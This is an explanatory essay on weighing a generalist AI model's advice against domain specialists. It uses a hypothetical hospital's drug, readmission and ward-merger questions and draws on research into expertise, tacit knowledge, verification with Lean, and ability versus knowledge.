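# How far to trust a highly capable AI adviser in a field where it has no experience

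## General ability, domain grounding and deference

A generalist model, such as GPT, Gemini or Claude, is an AI model trained on broad data and sold for any use. People ask these models questions about medicine, law, engineering and management, and the answers often read like a specialist's. But a generalist model usually has no experience in the field. It has no cases of its own, little information about the place where its advice will be used, and no record of how earlier advice turned out. The alternative is a person with that experience, or a specialist model, which is an AI system trained, tuned or equipped with sources for one field. Anyone who can ask both has to decide how much weight to give each answer. That depends on the adviser's general ability, its domain grounding, and what the person asking plans to do with the answer.

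### General ability

General ability is skill at reasoning and learning that carries over from one field to another. The main evidence for it in AI models comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, which we would not expect if their skills were unrelated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as between benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

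The reason the scores move together is less clear. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* sets out two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on many of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look about the same in either world. For someone with a question from an obscure field, a high score elsewhere is a good sign in the deep world, but in the contingent world it means little unless a developer has trained the model on something similar. The post finds slight evidence for the contingent world. One shared dimension accounts for about half of the variance in scores. A second, weaker pattern is that Claude models did well at multi-step tasks with tools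 and less well at vision and advanced mathematics, roughly in line with what their developer had worked on. That analysis predates the current models, so these particular strengths may have shifted.

The best generalist models of late 2026 have a great deal of general ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The leading models still differ by subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, ranks Astra first overall but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at software engineering. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged the next Claude model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He finds the remaining gaps harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors or invented facts.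 Results are weaker on ordinary work inside an organisation. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on recurring tasks from their own workplace, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard they expect of human work. The two best models averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tried six models, including the two newest leaders, and none met the standard for employees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its systems carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still judge which ideas and results to pursue. Even on delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, OpenAI's agents finish 46%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

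### The four parts of domain grounding

Domain grounding is what an adviser gets from the field itself: explicit knowledge, tacit knowledge, local facts, and a history of judgments corrected by outcomes. Training text gives a generalist model a lot of some of these and almost none of others.

Explicit knowledge is what people in a field can write down and pass on, such as doses, statutes, building codes and trial results. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of a banana cake, whose measurements and steps anyone can copy from a cookbook. Generalist models are strongest at this kind of knowledge because their training text covers much of what fields have published, and a search tool can fetch some of the rest. Unpublished protocols and very recent findings may still be missing. Even when knowledge is published, a model may leave it out of its answer. *OpenTumorBoard*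 (2026) compared nine open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) with real specialists on 4,844 questions from tumour boards, the meetings at which doctors from several specialties discuss a cancer patient. The models came closest to the specialists on clarification questions, averaging 3.30 out of 5. They did much worse at suggesting clinical trials and discussing evidence, where their training on published text might have been expected to help most.

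Tacit knowledge is skill that practitioners have but cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before the monitor shows anything, without being able to name the sign. If nobody has written the sign down, it is not in a model's training text. A model might still learn it, because tacit knowledge leaves traces in what experts do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can uncover tacit knowledge from experts' responses and actions and put it into words for novices. But the model needs records of those responses and actions, and in many fields these are private or do not exist.

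*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) notes that written examinations do not reliably predict trainees' clinical competence, and that AI systems have likewise done better on fixed test questions than in live clinical settings. It also reports that an AI system performed at expert level in real-time video consultations. So AI systems can close the gap between test and clinical performance, at least when developers build them for the clinical setting.

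Local facts are true in one place at one time, such as who covers the night shift, how long the laboratory takes, and which nearby clinics have free appointments. They rarely appear in training text, and when they do, they go out of date. People can supply them, but this takes more work than it sounds. In *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026), a team used Claude Opus 4.5, a generalist model, to search patients' notes for reasons they had returned to a San Francisco hospital. The team had to revise its instructions to the model several times. The fourth version added examples of things the hospital could not change, such as a patient choosing to leave or missing a scheduled appointment, and a clinician reviewed the output for four patients. The fifth narrowed the work to four groups of diagnoses, and the clinician and a data scientist both reviewed the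 output for eight patients.

A surgeon chooses an operation, sees how the patient does, and chooses differently next time, building up a history of judgments corrected by outcomes. A generalist model has some of this at second hand, because its training text contains many reports of how other people's judgments turned out, but its own answers in the field have mostly not been corrected. Mathematics and programming are the big exceptions, because a computer can check an answer at once. Developers use such checks in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for answers that pass. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this method has driven the gains in both subjects but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The article gives an example from the tests behind *AI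 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models had to design new evaluations of AI for METR, an organisation that runs such evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models did improve, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar". Epoch AI also cautions that the recent acceleration in AI progress may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

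Years in a job do not guarantee this kind of grounding in people either. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that experience produces reliable judgment only in fields that are regular enough to learn and that provide feedback.

### A hospital with three questions

Consider a hypothetical hospital whose staff put three questions to a generalist model.

- Question A: Which of two drugs suits a patient with an unusual combination of conditions? This calls mostly for explicit knowledge, combined in a way that few doctors have had occasion to try, plus details of the patient that the doctor can type in.
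- Question B: Which current patients will need readmission within 30 days? This calls for a history of judgments corrected by outcomes, because the adviser has to know which kinds of patients actually came back, preferably to this hospital.
- Question C: Would merging two wards work here? This calls for local facts and for the tacit knowledge of the people who run the wards, and hardly anyone has seen enough mergers to learn much from their outcomes.

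Hospitals care about question B partly because high readmission rates bring financial penalties and may be a sign that patients leave too early. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (2024) describes one form of the task, using records from four New York hospitals. A model reads the history-and-physical note, which is available earlier than the discharge note, and estimates the patient's chance of returning within 30 days of discharge. The hospital learns within weeks whether each prediction was right, so it can collect thousands of corrected cases for question B, whereas it may have one or none for question C.

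The model will probably answer all three questions in equally good prose.

### Deferring, consulting and checking

Deferring to an adviser means adopting its judgment because it is the adviser's, without checking the reasons. A doctor who asks question A and prescribes whatever drug the model recommends is deferring. She is consulting the model if she weighs its answer alongside her own considerations. The answer might, for example, remind her of a kidney problem she had overlooked. She is checking the answer if she examines the reasons for it, for example by looking up a drug interaction it mentions. Once she has confirmed the interaction, her decision rests on the published evidence for it, and the model's lack of experience hardly matters on that point.

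Checking takes time and often the same expertise that the person wanted an adviser for. A patient who asks question A could read the same source as the doctor and still not know how to interpret it. For question C, there is nothing to look up. Some deference is therefore hard to avoid, and people have always relied on it. They trust doctors, lawyers and auditors without following most of the reasoning.

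*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) starts from the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority. On this definition, an adviser is an authority for a particular person, in a particular field and at a particular time, if the adviser is in a much better position to know and can and will help, and the person correctly believes this. The same model could therefore be an authority on drugs for a patient but not for a specialist pharmacist, and for neither of them on whether to merge hospital wards. Philosophers disagree about whether an authority's judgment should replace one's own reasons (preemption) or be weighed with them (the total-evidence view). Lange defends a version of the total-evidence view and would withhold deference on any question outside the field in which the system has proved itself. He thinks that few current AI systems easily qualify as authorities,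 though narrow systems for reading medical images come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation.

People who cannot check an adviser's reasons tend to go by how confident the adviser sounds. This is sensible only if the adviser is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should turn out to be correct. A well-calibrated adviser can still be poorly informed. If 15% of a hospital's patients return, an adviser that gives every patient a 15% chance of returning has excellent calibration but is no help with question B.

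### Two errors and their costs

A person choosing between advisers can go wrong by following one that lacks grounding in the field, or by ignoring a better one because it lacks credentials. Lange's terms for much the same mistakes are blind deference and irrational scepticism.

Following an ungrounded adviser risks whatever harm a wrong answer would cause, which for question A could be the patient's death. The risk is highest with an out-of-domain question, which needs grounding the adviser lacks, even if it resembles questions the adviser answers well. For example, a question about two drugs in a common illness looks much like a question about the same drugs in a rare combination of illnesses, and the answers look alike too. Lange argues that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that help people notice when a human expert is beyond their expertise. This seems too strong for current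 models, which do express doubt, though they may not do so at the right moments. Over time, specialists who routinely defer may also lose the skill they need to catch mistakes.

The loss from ignoring a better adviser is the difference in quality between the advice taken and the advice available, and it is easy to miss. If a patient does badly on a drug that a senior doctor chose, nobody files an incident report because the model had recommended a different one. A hospital that learns only from incident reports will therefore see many cases where staff wrongly followed the model but almost none where they wrongly ignored it.

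Credentials can also mislead someone choosing between two AI systems, because general-purpose models sometimes match or outperform those labelled as medical. In *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025), general-purpose models tended to outperform medical ones on multiple tasks, particularly at answering questions. In *OpenTumorBoard*, the medical models did no better than the general ones, and the strongest of them, Meditron3-70B, only matched Ministral 3 14B, a general-purpose model about a fifth of its size. Both studies used small or freely downloadable models, so their results may not apply to a specialist product built on one of the leading models. A general model that beats a medical one may still not be good enough to follow. The top scorer on the tumour-board questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached only 3.43 out of 5 for clinical equivalence to the specialists'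 answers. According to the emergency-department study, a general-purpose model might treat "abdominal pain with guarding" (where the muscles tense against the examiner's hand, a possible sign of an emergency) much like non-specific abdominal pain.

Which error is worse depends on the stakes and on how easily someone can undo the decision. If the hospital uses the answer to question B only to choose which patients to call after discharge, a false alarm results in one unnecessary call. Merging wards is much harder to undo. Banning the model entirely would prevent the first error, but the hospital would then commit the second whenever the model had the better answer.

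### The order of the steps

The hospital would first sort its questions by what it takes to answer them, since different kinds of question need different grounding. Where the AI lacks that grounding, the hospital has to judge how far general ability can replace experience, then test that judgment by comparing the AI's answers with the specialist's on its own cases. It also checks whether the AI is more often right in this field when it is more confident. Staff need to recognise confident answers that lack grounding and supply what is missing where they can. The hospital can then decide how much weight to give the AI and the specialist when they disagree. Once people use the advice every day, the hospital has to keep them from copying or ignoring it out of habit, and write standing rules that someone revises as the models change.

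## Sort the question by what it takes to answer it

Three tests are enough to begin sorting the hospital's questions. Can someone without experience in the field easily check the answer? If not, can people learn anything useful from experience in the field? And if they can, have they written those lessons down, or are the lessons tacit or local? Checking comes first because a person who can confirm an answer has little need to defer to anyone.

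### Can someone check the answer cheaply?

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Trying every combination on a lock takes hours, but anyone can see when the lock opens.

Historical ciphers are a good example. In September 2026 Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image of a coded letter that Napoleon had ordered sent to one of his generals in 1809. The model deciphered it in six hours. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. He told Live Science, for *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, that he trusted the result because it was "mechanically testable", meaning that a wrong key has essentially no chance of producing coherent text that also fits the history. He still asked Satoshi Tomokiyo,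 who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it, but confirming a solution presumably takes an expert much less time than finding one.

*GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a similar case, in which Carter Leffer asked the model to try to break any of the unbroken messages on a website about Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The model picked a message, guessed that it might contain the repeated place name "Rosenow", wrote its own simulator of the machine, and found the key. Here too, anyone can check the key by seeing whether it turns the message into readable text.

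Some ciphers are harder to check. Vals AI, which evaluates AI models, describes how one of its staff got Claude Fable 5.1 to solve a historical cipher. He told the model to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers, and he suspects that many of the unsolved ones can't be verified quickly. If a short message has several readable solutions, a historian has to judge which one fits the period. Tomokiyo says that people using AI have cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September, and that the remaining ones are hard because there is less relevant data. The shortage of data probably makes their solutions harder to check too.

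Checking a mathematical proof used to take a lot of work. When OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026, its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness in such specialised areas is hard to establish without expert review. The programming language Lean greatly reduces that work. A mathematician or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a computer checks every step. Reporting on ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August, SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that the check either passes or fails, so nobody has to trust the model. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one people wanted proved.

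That can be a small job. One of OpenAI's October papers proves in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody could previously rule them out. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the Lean version of the theorem is nine lines long and uses the standard library's own definition of the function. Someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true can read those nine lines carefully and rely on the computer's check of the proof instead of reading the 199 pages.

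It can also be a large one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this at once. But in the AI company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. Running the check can also be difficult. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him time on a 96-core machine.

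The October release also included many results that no computer had checked. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and Leech and colleagues count 42% with a complete Lean proof. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Fourteen more papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

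Even when a paper comes with Lean code, the code may cover less than the paper does. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Xena found about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" might assume that a computer had checked the main result.

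Before relying on a check, it helps to ask which part of the answer it covers and who can do it. Sometimes people can check an answer without fully understanding it. Lean (2026) describes how a team led by Johan Commelin did this when they verified and simplified a proof that Peter Scholze, the mathematician who wrote it, still had doubts about. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, offers instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. For most questions that people ask advisers, there is no tool like Lean, so it matters what the adviser has learned from the field.

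### Does the field offer anything for experience to learn?

An experienced adviser is worth following only if the experience taught them something. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the standard account of when it does. Klein had spent his career studying experts who make good decisions under pressure, such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had spent his on errors of judgment, including those of professionals. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

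Klein's examples include a study of nurses in newborn intensive care. The nurses could detect that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. The researchers went through specific incidents with them and identified a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital.

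Kahneman's side starts with the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts by simple statistical models. The outcomes ranged from success at college to violence. The models used only part of the information the clinicians had but were more accurate in almost every case.

One reason is that people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice, which makes them less accurate. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from their scores on a personality test, then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. The formula used no information that the clinician lacked, but it applied the same rule every time.

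Kahneman and Klein reconcile the two sides by treating skilled intuition as recognition. Something in the situation acts as a cue, the cue brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. A nurse recognises a sick baby in much the same way as a child recognises a dog. This can work only under certain conditions:

- **Valid cues.** Something that people can observe must have a stable link to what happens next. Kahneman and Klein call a field with such links a high-validity environment.
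- **Practice.** The person must have met enough cases to learn the cues. Chess masters need an estimated 10,000 hours, although most skills take far less.
- **Prompt, clear feedback.** The person must find out soon, and without ambiguity, whether each judgment was right.

A high-validity environment can still be full of uncertainty. A good poker player loses many hands, but skill improves the odds, and players can learn it. Kahneman and Klein put medicine and firefighting at fairly high validity. They put individual share prices and long-term political forecasts at about zero, partly because of Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts. If public information reliably predicted a share price, the price would already reflect it.

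Many jobs have valid cues but poor feedback. *Expertise*, a chapter of notes for a course on decision making, gives the examples of recruiters, who typically do not see how the people they select perform, and judges, who get no rapid feedback on their parole decisions. Even valid cues and good feedback do not guarantee skill. The chapter describes an experiment in which 72 MBA students each made 20 offers for a company whose value they did not know, and saw the result each time. The best offer was zero, but only five students worked this out. Twenty rounds is not much practice, and a bad offer sometimes pays off by luck, so the experiment does not show that people could never learn the task. But it is a reason to ask what an adviser has learned as well as what experience they have.

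People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, where feedback is accurate, from "wicked" ones, where it is misleading. One of his examples is an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he was infecting them. Each case added to his experience and confidence, but he would have been a very poor adviser.

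Larrick and Feiler's handbook chapter describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify. (Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, draw on Hogarth and on Kahneman and Klein.) They also draw on the psychologist James Shanteau, who reviewed the evidence by profession in 1992:

- Experts did well as livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts.
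- Experienced professionals did poorly as stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.
- Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

Shanteau found that the fields where experts performed well had more predictable outcomes and better feedback. They also tended to involve things that stay still while the expert examines them, such as soil or grain.

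The professions on both lists matter most for sorting questions. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern "fractionated expertise", meaning that a professional can be an expert in some tasks of a job and not in others, and they think it is the norm. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a company will do well, but not whether its shares are underpriced. So "Is this person an expert?" is too broad a question, and the hospital should ask whether the person has had practice and feedback on the particular task.

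Asking experts how sure they are does not work well. Kahneman learned this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He left each interview convinced that he knew how the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling of conviction did not go away. He and Klein argue that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, not on how good it is, so several weak pieces of evidence that all point the same way can make a person very sure. People also cannot tell by introspection whether a hunch comes from skill or from a mental shortcut.

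Klein is more optimistic about some professions. The experts he studied seemed less prone to overconfidence, perhaps because their mistakes had direct consequences for them. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence. If a field gives clear feedback, its specialists are probably worth listening to when they say a question is outside their area. Certainty from a specialist whose field gives poor feedback is not worth much.

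If a field offers little to learn, experience is no reason to prefer the specialist. The generalist model is not necessarily a better choice, since it cannot find strong cues where none exist. The best adviser is often a formula. Kahneman and Klein cite a later review of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, in which statistical methods did better than people in 63, about equally well in 65, and worse in 8. They do not conclude that people are incompetent, since people usually find simple and valid cues where these exist. Statistical methods do better when the cues are weak, because they can detect such cues across a large number of cases and then use them consistently. The formulas in these studies were still often wrong, though less often than the people.

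To build a useful formula, someone has to know which variables to include, and there must be a measurable outcome and a body of similar cases. Conditions must also stay stable enough that the formula does not go out of date, and the benefit must justify the effort and expense of building it. If a question meets none of these requirements and also gives people no practice or feedback, nobody has earned much deference on it.

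### Is the lesson written down, tacit or local?

Even when nobody can easily check the answer and experience does teach something, a generalist model could have learned the same thing from text if people have written it down.

Experts who write down their methods often leave out more than they realise. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. The design was in the scientific literature, but no laboratory got the laser to work from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one, and some failed even with that contact. The papers were not wrong, and the scientists who wrote them had not necessarily hidden anything. Much of what mattered was missing because nobody had thought to write it down.

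In his later work Collins separates three reasons why knowledge stays tacit, and they have different consequences for an AI adviser.

- *Nobody has got round to saying it.* People keep some things secret, take others for granted, or do not know what the other person is missing. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge. A model can learn it as soon as someone records it.
- *It is in the body.* A surgeon knows how hard to pull on a stitch without being able to state the force. This somatic tacit knowledge matters a great deal for doing the operation, but less for advice about whether to operate.
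- *It belongs to a group.* People learn by living among others when a rule really applies and when everyone ignores it. Collins calls this collective tacit knowledge, and has long doubted that machines can acquire it without taking part in society.

His doubt looks too strong for society at large, since current models, trained on an enormous amount of human conversation, handle most everyday conventions well. It is more convincing for a single ward. If the night staff have an unspoken agreement about when to wake the consultant, there may be no text for a model to learn it from.

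The neonatal nurses had tacit knowledge of the relational kind. Researchers drew out the signs of infection from them and used these in a training programme for new nurses, which spread widely. Anyone could then read about signs that they would previously have had to ask an experienced nurse about. Interviewing the right people can therefore move a question into a different category even if the AI hasn't changed.

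Another kind of knowledge is local knowledge, which the economist Friedrich Hayek described in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* as knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail empty or half-full. The shipper could put what he knows in one sentence, such as that a ship leaves on Thursday and has room. But that fact is useful only to someone who has it before Thursday, and no textbook will contain it. Hayek was arguing against central planning. Planners work from statistics, which lump together details that a decision may depend on, so he wanted to leave such decisions to the people on the spot.

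A generalist model is in some ways in the position of Hayek's planner, except that it can take in details about a single case if someone types them in. That person has to know which details matter. Hayek also recognised that the person on the spot doesn't know what is happening everywhere else. In his market economy, prices carry that information. A ward manager considering a merger has no such price, and a model trained on accounts of other hospitals' mergers could provide information that her own experience cannot.

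A quick way to tell these cases apart is to ask an experienced person to write down what the model would need to know. If they can point to a guideline or a textbook, the model has probably seen it. If they list facts about this building and this week, the knowledge is local, and someone can give it to the model. If they say "you'd have to see it", the knowledge is tacit, and the hospital should be slow to replace that person.

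### Sorting the three hospital questions

For question A, about the patient with an unusual combination of conditions, a doctor can easily check parts of the answer, such as doses and known interactions, but no reference book will confirm that one drug is better for this patient. Medicine is regular enough for doctors to learn a lot from experience about each condition separately. But Kahneman and Klein note that physicians sometimes meet diagnostic problems that are entirely new to them, and a rare combination puts even a senior doctor in a similar position. Most of the relevant knowledge is in print, so the generalist model is a serious candidate here.

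For question B, which patients will need readmission within 30 days, nobody can check a prediction on the day of discharge. But the outcomes arrive within a month, so the hospital can build up a record of how accurate the adviser is. A formula suits this question because there are many past cases and probably many weak cues. The lessons are in the hospital's records rather than a senior doctor's memory, because a doctor may never hear about a patient who comes back to a different team. Acting on the predictions could make the environment wicked. If staff call the patients with the highest predicted risk, and the calls work, those patients stay well and the predictions look wrong.

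Question C is whether merging two wards would work here. Nobody can check the answer before the merger, and the results afterwards are ambiguous. Costs may fall for some other reason, or the new ward may struggle because of a flu season. Hardly anyone sees enough mergers to learn much about whether they succeed. People with experience of these two wards do know a lot about them, and nearly all of that knowledge is tacit or local.

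| Question | Can someone check the answer before acting? | Can experience teach it? | Where is the knowledge? | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Which drug? | In part: doses and known interactions | Yes for each condition, little for the combination | Mostly in print | The generalist model and a specialist, with a doctor checking what she can |
| B: Who will return? | No, but the outcome is clear within 30 days | Yes, though the cues are probably weak | In the hospital's own records | Whichever adviser has the best record on past patients, quite possibly a formula |
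| C: Merge the wards? | No | Little about mergers, a lot about these wards | Tacit and local | Ward staff about the wards; nobody has earned deference on the outcome |

Question C is easier to handle in parts. The staff who write the rota can say which shifts the merged ward would struggle to cover. Published reports mostly cover what has gone wrong when other hospitals merged wards, so a generalist model can answer that part with sources a manager can look up. Whether the merger will work will still be uncertain after both parts are answered, and the hospital might do better to try it for three months, in a way it can undo, than to look for a wiser adviser.

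## Judge how far general ability can replace experience

A generalist model that gives advice in a field where it has no experience relies on general ability instead. Psychologists have studied the same substitution in people since the 1980s, mostly by comparing able people who know little about a subject with less able people who know a lot about it. The people who know more usually do better, but ability often still helps.

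### Horses, soccer and baseball

One of the best-known studies, *A Day at the Races* (Ceci and Liker, 1986), tested how well 30 regular racegoers could work out from published facts which horse would start as the favourite. Fourteen did well enough to count as experts. They combined many facts about each horse in their heads, and some of them had low IQ scores. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) gives the average IQ as 100.8 for the experts and 99.3 for the others, so intelligence does not seem to explain who became an expert. But it also cites a reanalysis in which experts with higher IQs tended to be better at picking the top horse (a correlation of 0.35), while non-experts with higher IQs tended to be worse at it (−0.25). With groups this small, both correlations could be due to chance.

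In a much larger study, *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, Schneider, Körkel and Weinert (1989) gave 576 German schoolchildren a quiz about soccer and a test of verbal ability, then played them a story about a soccer match. Children who knew a lot about soccer but scored low on ability did better than children with the opposite profile on every measure. In a second experiment, 185 children tried to recall as much of the story as they could. Seventh-graders who knew soccer well recalled 19 to 20 of its 36 ideas, while those who did not recalled about 13. Ability made almost no difference within either group. Across the tests in this experiment, ability typically explained 1–3% of the variation between children, while soccer knowledge usually explained more than 25%.

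There were two exceptions. The researchers had planted contradictions in the story, such as calling the hero a fast player and later a slow one, and a child could catch some of these without knowing anything about soccer. Among the seventh-graders, the more able children caught more of them. Children who knew little about soccer also did as well as the experts at picking out which sentences on a list came from the story. The novices' disadvantage shrank as they got more prompts, which is mildly encouraging for a doctor who plans to give a model the details of a case.

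Schneider and colleagues hesitated to generalise because the story they used was easy to read. They expected ability to matter more when the task is harder or the person knows less. Schneider and Bjorklund, in *Expertise, aptitude, and strategic remembering*, later found that ability mattered more when children had to sort and recall items related to soccer. Low-IQ experts did about as well as high-IQ novices, but high-IQ experts did better than both.

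David Hambrick and Randall Engle found in 2002 that knowledge did not make up for a weaker working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Adults listened to made-up radio broadcasts of baseball games and then answered questions about them. Knowing baseball helped a great deal, but people with better working memory remembered more, even among those who knew a lot about the game. Hahn and Kellogg (2018) describe this as the rich getting richer, because a good memory seems to help people retrieve and use what they know. They also describe studies suggesting that knowledge can make up for weaker ability. For example, spatial ability predicted how well geologists mapped bedrock only among those with less knowledge of geology.

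In the studies that Hambrick and colleagues review, practice explained 45% of the variation in how well pianists played unfamiliar music at sight, and working memory explained another 7%. In poker, knowledge explained 36% of the variation in skill and working memory explained 7%. Across 19 studies of chess, the average correlation between cognitive ability and skill was 0.22. *Limits on the Predictive Power of Domain-Specific Experience and Knowledge* likewise concludes that experience matters most but that working memory still helps highly experienced people.

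### Ability and knowledge at work

Most of these studies are small, and many are about games. Personnel psychologists have much more data, because they have spent decades comparing people's test scores with supervisors' ratings of their work. They call the correlation between the two the test's validity. A 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which became the standard reference, put the validity of general cognitive ability tests at 0.51 and that of job knowledge tests at 0.48. These figures made ability look like a fair substitute for knowledge.

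Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, lowered most of the estimates and changed the order.

| What the employer looks at | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample (doing a piece of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
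| Work experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The dispute over cognitive ability is about a statistical correction. In the studies behind the old figure, the average correlation was only 0.28. Correcting for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings raises it to 0.36. Schmidt and Hunter's figure of 0.51 also includes a correction for range restriction. If an employer hires only high scorers, its employees have similar scores, and the test looks less useful than it would among all applicants. But Sackett and colleagues point out that the employers in these studies had not used the test to choose their staff. Hiring could have narrowed the range enough to justify the correction only if the methods they did use correlated at least 0.80 with the test, which is implausible. The new estimate of 0.31 omits the correction for range restriction and adds data from other studies.

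Other personnel psychologists object that making no correction goes too far. They also object that an average across all jobs hides the greater importance of ability in complex jobs. The second objection is relevant to a hospital, where many jobs are complex. Even so, the revised figures fit the laboratory studies. Ability, with a validity of 0.31, accounts for about a tenth of the variation in rated performance, and job knowledge accounts for about a sixth.

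Work experience comes last by a wide margin. The old figure measures time in the current job and the new one measures relevant experience before being hired, but both are far below the figure for job knowledge. A hospital would learn much more from testing what a specialist knows than from hearing that she has done the work for 20 years.

### When outsiders do better

Outsiders sometimes solve problems that insiders could not. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 problems on InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solutions to scientific problems. The companies' own laboratories had already tried and failed to solve most of them, sometimes for years. Outsiders solved 49 of the 166. The researchers asked people who submitted solutions to rate how far the problem lay from their own expertise, on a scale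 from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Each step away from their field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. This effect is small, and the evidence for it is borderline because the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out solutions by teams.

They suggest that people from another field see a problem differently and try different methods, and cite a physicist who solved a chemical engineering problem using principles of electromagnetism. This seems promising for a generalist model, which has read about both subjects, although the winners were not amateurs. About 65% of survey respondents had doctorates, and nearly three quarters of the winners built on solutions that they or someone else had already developed. People who listed fewer scientific interests were also slightly more likely to win, so successful outsiders tended to be specialists in another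 field.

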